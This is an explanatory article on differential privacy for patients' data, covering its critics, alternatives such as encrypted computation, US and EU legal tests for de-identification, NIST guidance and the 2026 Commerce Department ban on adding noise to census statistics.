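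*An exercise in careful misreading* (2014), a blog post by a differential privacy researcher, replies to a critique of this kind. The critics wrote that "the true values could be almost anything". The post calls this misleading, because an analyst who knows the distribution of the noise can calculate how far off an answer is likely to be. It concedes that differential privacy gives only probabilistic guarantees and is probably unsuitable where the law demands certainty.

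A single count would have errors in the thousands only if ε were about 0.001, which is far stricter than most data holders choose. But even at ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 14, so the doctor could not tell three cases from none. The critics are right that a noisy database is no use for spotting a small outbreak. The doctor needs an authorised official to look up the exact number, and differential privacy does not prevent that.

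Differential privacy was designed to answer a limited number of statistical questions with a small ε. In *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2021) argue that using it to release whole datasets, train models or collect data continuously requires such a large ε that the guarantee means little. Two of them later co-wrote the review that found membership attacks on trained models to be weak in realistic conditions, so they doubt both the protection and the need for it.

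Their criticism applies well to some of the health releases, such as Google's mobility reports, whose privacy budget resets every day. It is less convincing for medical images, because models pretrained on similar X-rays have kept most of their accuracy at an ε of 1. Where only a large ε is practical, the best reply is Cyffers's argument that data holders may otherwise choose a method with no guarantee.

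### Other ways to protect patients' data

Data holders have alternatives to differential privacy, but most of these control who sees the records rather than what the results reveal.

| Method | What it protects | What it leaves exposed | How to combine it with differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure research environment | Records, because researchers cannot take copies away | Anything the approved results reveal | Add noise to results before they leave |
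| Access agreement | Patients, as long as recipients keep their promises | Everything, if a recipient cheats or loses the data | Require users of noisy data to sign one too |
| Encrypted computation | Each hospital's records from the other hospitals | Anything the final result reveals | Add noise before decrypting the result |
| Federated learning without noise | Raw records, which stay at each hospital | Anything the updates and finished model reveal | Use DP-SGD or add noise to the updates |

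In a secure research environment, researchers analyse exact records on the data holder's computers, and staff check each result before it leaves. This suits studies of rare diseases, where noise would hide the answer. But two results that each look harmless can together reveal a patient, like the two sickle-cell counts that differed by one villager. Staff who check results one at a time can miss this, whereas a privacy budget covers all the results.

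An access agreement can justify a somewhat larger ε when only a few vetted researchers receive the results, because the data holder can punish them for misuse.

Encrypted computation lets hospitals calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Suppose three hospitals have 12, 7 and 5 patients with a rare disease and want the total. The first hospital picks three random numbers that add up to 12, such as 40, −31 and 3. It keeps one and sends one to each of the other hospitals, which do the same with their own counts. Each hospital then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum, and the three sums add up to 24. No hospital has seen another's count, but the first two can combine their counts and subtract 19 from the total to find that the third has 5 patients.

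Differential privacy can hide this if the hospitals add noise to the total before anyone sees it. Together they then add about as much noise as one trusted organisation would, instead of each hospital adding the full amount. Rahimian and colleagues warn that encrypted computation can require more computing power and expertise than many health organisations have, although recent systems have made it practical for some joint analyses. Special hardware that isolates a calculation from the rest of the computer is a faster option.

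Federated learning is easier to run, but hospitals still need to add noise to stop attackers from reconstructing images from the model updates. Rahimian and colleagues found that health systems often combine several of these tools without tracking a single privacy budget. A hospital that adds noise to its federated updates and also publishes noisy statistics about the same patients has to count both against the same budget.

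## What laws, regulators and official guidance require

Neither the main US health-privacy law nor its European counterparts require differential privacy. The legal test is how easily someone could identify a patient, and the data holder must show that the risk is low enough. Differential privacy can supply part of the evidence. In June 2026, however, the US Department of Commerce banned its two statistical agencies from adding noise to what they publish.

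### Two routes under US health law

Most American hospitals, doctors and health insurers must follow the privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. The rule stops applying to records once the holder has de-identified them by one of two methods.

The first, called Safe Harbor, lists 18 kinds of identifier that the holder must delete, including names, telephone numbers, medical record numbers and full-face photographs. The holder must cut dates to the year and merge all ages above 89 into one group. The holder may keep only the first three digits of a ZIP code, and only if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. Under this rule, Governor Weld's record would have lost the full birth date and ZIP code that Sweeney used.

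A hospital that uses HIPAA's Safe Harbor method must delete every identifier on the method's list, even if it also applies differential privacy. The method does not require it to add noise.

The second route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of identification is "very small" and document how they reached that conclusion. The expert considers whether an anticipated recipient could identify a person using the data alone or together with other reasonably available information.

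Differential privacy suits this route because its limit holds whatever other information the recipient has, and no expert can list all of that information. Suppose an attacker would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a patient's complete list of diagnoses if her record were not in the data. Under pure differential privacy, including the record can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 10,000 at ε = 1, 20 in 10,000 at ε = 3 and 3,000 in 10,000 at ε = 8. No expert could call a 30% chance very small without further evidence, such as the tighter calculations for Gaussian noise.

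The Department of Health and Human Services, which enforces HIPAA, published guidance on the two routes to de-identification in 2012 but gave no number for a "very small" risk of re-identification. Experts who work with ordinary tables can borrow the threshold of 0.09 that the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada use for published reports of clinical trials. It corresponds to hiding each patient in a group of at least 11. Experts have no similar precedent for judging whether an ε of 3 makes the risk small enough.

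The two routes were written for records and are hard to apply to trained models. A file of model parameters has no column of names to delete, yet the language model that Li and colleagues trained on Yale hospital notes could reproduce patients' names and dates when prompted. A developer who wants to publish such a model could train it with DP-SGD, treating all of a patient's records as one unit, and give the expert a proven limit on how much any one patient's records can influence the model.

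### Models trained on genomic data

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls its most sensitive genomic data by contract. Researchers apply for access, describe their project and promise not to pass the data on. In a 2025 notice, NIH extended these controls to generative AI models trained on controlled-access human genomic data. Researchers may not share such a model outside the approved project or keep it after the project closes, because it could reveal parts of the data. NIH also asked researchers how they might share these models safely.

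The restriction depends on which data went into the model, and the notice sets no ε below which a developer may release the model. An exception for differentially private models would fit NIH's reason for the rule, since DP-SGD limits what a model can retain about one participant. NIH would still have to decide how to handle relatives, whose genomes overlap, and participants who appear in several projects.

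### When Europe treats data as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, but not anonymous data. To decide whether data is anonymous, a data holder must consider all the means that the holder or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use to identify the person, taking account of cost, time and available technology.

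In 2014, a group of European data-protection authorities split this test into three questions. Can anyone single out a person in the data, link two records about the same person, or infer something about them? Differential privacy with a small ε helps with the first two but only partly with the third, because it still allows inferences about a person from other people's records. The authorities also took the strict view that noisy answers remain personal data for any organisation that keeps the original records, because it could still work out whom the answers concern. Hospitals keep their original records, so on this view they could not treat their own noisy statistics as anonymous.

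The EU's Court of Justice has since put more weight on who holds the data. In September 2025, it ruled that coded data can remain personal for the sender, who has the key, but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. The case concerned coded comments that an EU agency had sent to the consultancy Deloitte. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The EU's data-protection authorities argued in February 2026 that this would narrow the definition too far, and urged legislators to reject it. The proposal needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

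Such a change would matter most to a university that receives coded records from a hospital. It would matter less to a hospital that publishes a model for anyone to download, because some people who download it may have the outside information needed for an attack.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, explained in Opinion 28/2024 when a trained model counts as anonymous. The developer must show that two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract training patients' data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data by querying it, even by accident. A model isn't anonymous simply because it consists of numbers. The Board counts differential privacy in a developer's favour, but it also expects tests against membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction.

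Under this opinion, a small ε for each patient would be strong evidence that a model is anonymous, but an ε of a billion would not, because it sets no useful limit on membership inference. The developer has a good reason to collect this evidence, because the GDPR does not apply to running an anonymous model. If the model is not anonymous, the developer needs a legal basis for using it, and mistakes in how the developer obtained the training data can also make later use unlawful.

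### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, created by a regulation that entered into force in March 2025, relies mainly on controlling access. A researcher will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. If anonymous data would serve the purpose, the body will provide only that. Otherwise, it can provide coded records, which the researcher must analyse inside a secure processing environment and may not try to re-identify. Only non-personal data may leave that environment. A researcher who needs only a few figures can instead ask the body to calculate them and return anonymous statistics. These rules are due to apply to most kinds of data from March 2029 and to some others, including genomic data, from March 2031.

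Differential privacy could help in deciding whether a table or a trained model is anonymous enough to release. The regulation sets no ε for this decision. If an access body made hundreds of projects on the same national records share one privacy budget, the noise would hide the rare conditions that researchers most need a national dataset to study. The body will probably have to add noise to routine tables and use human checks for small studies.

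### What NIST asks of a claim

The most detailed official guidance comes from NIST, the US standards institute. It published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025, replacing a 2023 draft. Near and Darais explain that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required this work. President Trump revoked that order before the final version came out. The guidelines are not binding on hospitals or companies.

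NIST (2025) wrote its guidelines on differential privacy partly because buyers have trouble judging software vendors' claims, such as a promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database. The guidelines are for policymakers and business owners as well as engineers, and they cover both statistics and machine learning. They come with sample code that readers can run to see how noise affects privacy and accuracy.

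The guidelines arrange the conditions for a sound guarantee as a pyramid. The stated ε and the unit of protection are at the top. They depend on correct algorithms and software, which depend on security, how the data holder collects the data and whom people have to trust. The table lists questions based on these conditions to ask anyone who claims differential privacy, with examples from health data.

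| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What are ε and δ, and which releases do they cover? | Google's mobility reports renewed each user's budget every day |
| Does the guarantee protect a row, a visit or a whole patient? | Most chest X-ray models protect single images, and many patients have several |
| Does the software do what the proof assumes? | The makers of Israel's birth data found a wrong sensitivity after publication |
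| How accurate are the results for small groups? | The same noise that hardly changes a count of 12,000 can swamp a count of 12 |
| Who can see the original records? | Noise in the results does not protect a stolen database |

A hospital could put these questions into a contract with a software supplier, but it would still have to decide which ε to accept. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guidelines, told NIST's news service that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness" and that data holders must decide each time.

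### The Commerce Department's ban on noise

On 4 June 2026, the US Secretary of Commerce signed an order that takes the decision away from two agencies. It applies to every statistical product that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) tells them to protect confidential data in this order:

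1. **Coarsening** is the preferred method. The agencies round figures, merge groups or publish ranges.
2. **Suppression**, which means leaving a figure out, is a last resort. The agencies may use it only if the law forbids coarsening or if coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.
3. **Noise infusion**, which means adding random values to the data, is forbidden for every product.

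The order does not change the laws that require both agencies to keep people's answers confidential. Before publishing any product, each agency must review the law that applies to it.

According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban covers not only differential privacy but also synthetic data and record swapping, the method the Bureau used for the three censuses before 2020. Products already published, including the 2020 census, stay as they are. The Bureau may keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more. Outside researchers who analyse confidential records in federal research centres can still use noise in their own papers, with a disclaimer that the views are theirs.

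The order does not apply to data published by health agencies such as NIH or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or to hospitals, universities or medical models. A hospital can still train a model with DP-SGD, as it could before June 2026. But the order affects health researchers' work indirectly, because they rely on census figures for the size of the population and on Census Bureau surveys for data on income and insurance.

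### The dispute over accuracy

The department gives accuracy as its reason. According to the Census Bureau, noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy, and the order makes accurate information the top priority. The concern has some basis, since noisy population counts can produce absurd death rates for small groups.

Critics reply that the agencies must now publish less or protect people less. Five statistical and population research organisations made this argument soon after the order. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the privacy researcher Desfontaines adds that the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy because it had found that outsiders could reconstruct individual records from swapped data. Among the methods that prevented this, differential privacy kept the statistics most useful. It also made errors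 in the statistics visible, whereas users of earlier censuses could more easily ignore the effects of swapping.

The two sides mean different things by accuracy. If a county has 14 uninsured infants, a published range of "10 to 19" is true, while a noisy figure of 17 is false but may be more useful. The difference is clearer when a researcher adds up figures for, say, 40 rural counties with four uninsured infants each. Rounding to the nearest ten turns every county's figure into zero, so the total is zero instead of 160. Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 has a standard deviation of 2.8 per county, about the same as the typical error from rounding to ten. But the errors from noise partly cancel, so the total would usually fall between about 125 and 195. The agency could also publish a rounded total for these 40 counties, but not for every group of counties someone might want to study.

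Suppressing one figure can force an agency to withhold others that need no protection. If the agency publishes a state's total and every county's figure except one, anyone can find the missing figure by subtraction, so the agency has to withhold at least one more county's figure.

*Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), from the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), points out that newer methods are often more accurate than rounding, and that even critics of the 2020 census's noise worry about the order. It predicts that rural places will lose the most. Kansas, for example, has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 people, and an agency may have to merge their figures with those of neighbouring counties. Researchers could apply to use the exact records in a secure centre, but small communities rarely have the staff or money to do so.

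A Census Bureau simulation gives an early indication of how much data will be lost under the ban. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports that, without noise, the Bureau could publish only about 10% of the current figures in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a set of detailed employment statistics. That dataset is unusually detailed, so the 10% figure is a poor guide to the effect on health insurance surveys.

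The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) is a more favourable example. It had studied adding noise to its company statistics and "was poised to go that route" when the order arrived. It switched to rounding and grouping, and reports that this lets it publish more data while protecting companies. BEA is presumably comparing this with its earlier practice of withholding figures, since it had not yet published the noisy version. Rounding and grouping can therefore improve on withholding figures, but this example does not show that they work better than noise.

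Accounts conflict about what the Census Bureau will drop. Its leaders answered questions at a statistics conference in Boston on 2 August 2026. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), which relied on audience members' notes, reported that officials confirmed whole datasets would disappear. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026), a blog post by the head of the non-profit Data Foundation, reported that the Bureau was discontinuing no data products. Both accounts could be partly right if a survey continues but some of its tables do not. Some experts and advocacy groups believe the order had political aims, which officials denied at the Boston session.

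An official there also said that small groups are the hardest to protect and have historically been "the ones who get hurt the most" by privacy methods. This applies to adding noise, and at least as much to merging or withholding the groups' figures.

### Delays to survey data

The first practical effect was a delay to the American Community Survey, a large annual survey that is the only source of local estimates for most of its topics. The Georgetown researchers use it to calculate how many children lack health insurance by age, race and income, and how many people in each county or school district have Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Officials also use the survey to check the quality of Medicaid's enrolment records.

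On 4 August, the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it could not yet set a date for the survey's 2025 estimates because it was looking for methods that complied with the order. The Bureau had protected the survey with older methods, including swapping and some synthetic values, rather than differential privacy, so the delay resulted from the breadth of the ban. National figures on health insurance come from a different survey, and the Bureau scheduled those for 15 September.

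A month later, more than 100 businesses, non-profits and academic organisations asked the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, to postpone the order. The Census Project's *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick Critical of Delay* (2026) called the delay unprecedented. In October, the Census Bureau (2026) scheduled the estimates for the 29th and released them that day. Its *2024 Data Release Schedule* (2025) gives 11 September for the previous year's figures, so researchers waited about seven weeks longer.

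Those estimates cover only places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a shorter set of tables. Research on smaller counties or neighbourhoods needs the five-year estimates, which combine five years of answers. On 4 December 2026, the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing the 2021–2025 edition in January 2027. The previous edition came out on 29 January 2026, so a January release would not in itself be a further delay. How much local detail the tables will contain is uncertain and matters more than the date. The Bureau has promised guidance when it publishes them.

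The Census Bureau plans to move the survey gradually to permitted methods by 2029. It had been preparing to use differential privacy again for the 2030 census and now has to find another method. It intends to publish trial data in mid-2027 and ask users for comments, much as it did before 2020. Health researchers will then be able to test whether death rates for small groups are more accurate or less accurate than they were with noise.

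Noise in census data affects Medicaid funding less than it affects local research. The federal government pays a larger share of Medicaid costs in states with lower incomes, using a formula based partly on state populations. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families notes that the 2020 census added no noise to state population totals, so removing noise would not make those totals more accurate.

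### A gold standard without a number

The Georgetown researchers and Desfontaines both report that differential privacy is widely considered the gold standard. That label refers to the kind of guarantee it gives, and regulators still have to decide how much protection to require. A law that required differential privacy without limiting ε would allow an ε of a billion. Requiring ε = 1 for everything would ruin some useful releases, and in others would protect patients no better than a looser limit.

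Regulators could instead set the largest acceptable chance that an attack succeeds, as the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada did with their threshold of 0.09. Each data holder would then work out which ε meets that limit for its own data. Regulators would have to agree on which attacks to count, what attackers already know, and whether the limit applies to one release or to everything a patient's records ever contribute to. No health regulator in the United States or the EU has settled these points for differential privacy. One hospital can therefore choose ε = 1 and another ε = 10, and both can call their models differentially private. Each still has to persuade an expert or a data-protection authority that its patients' privacy is protected.
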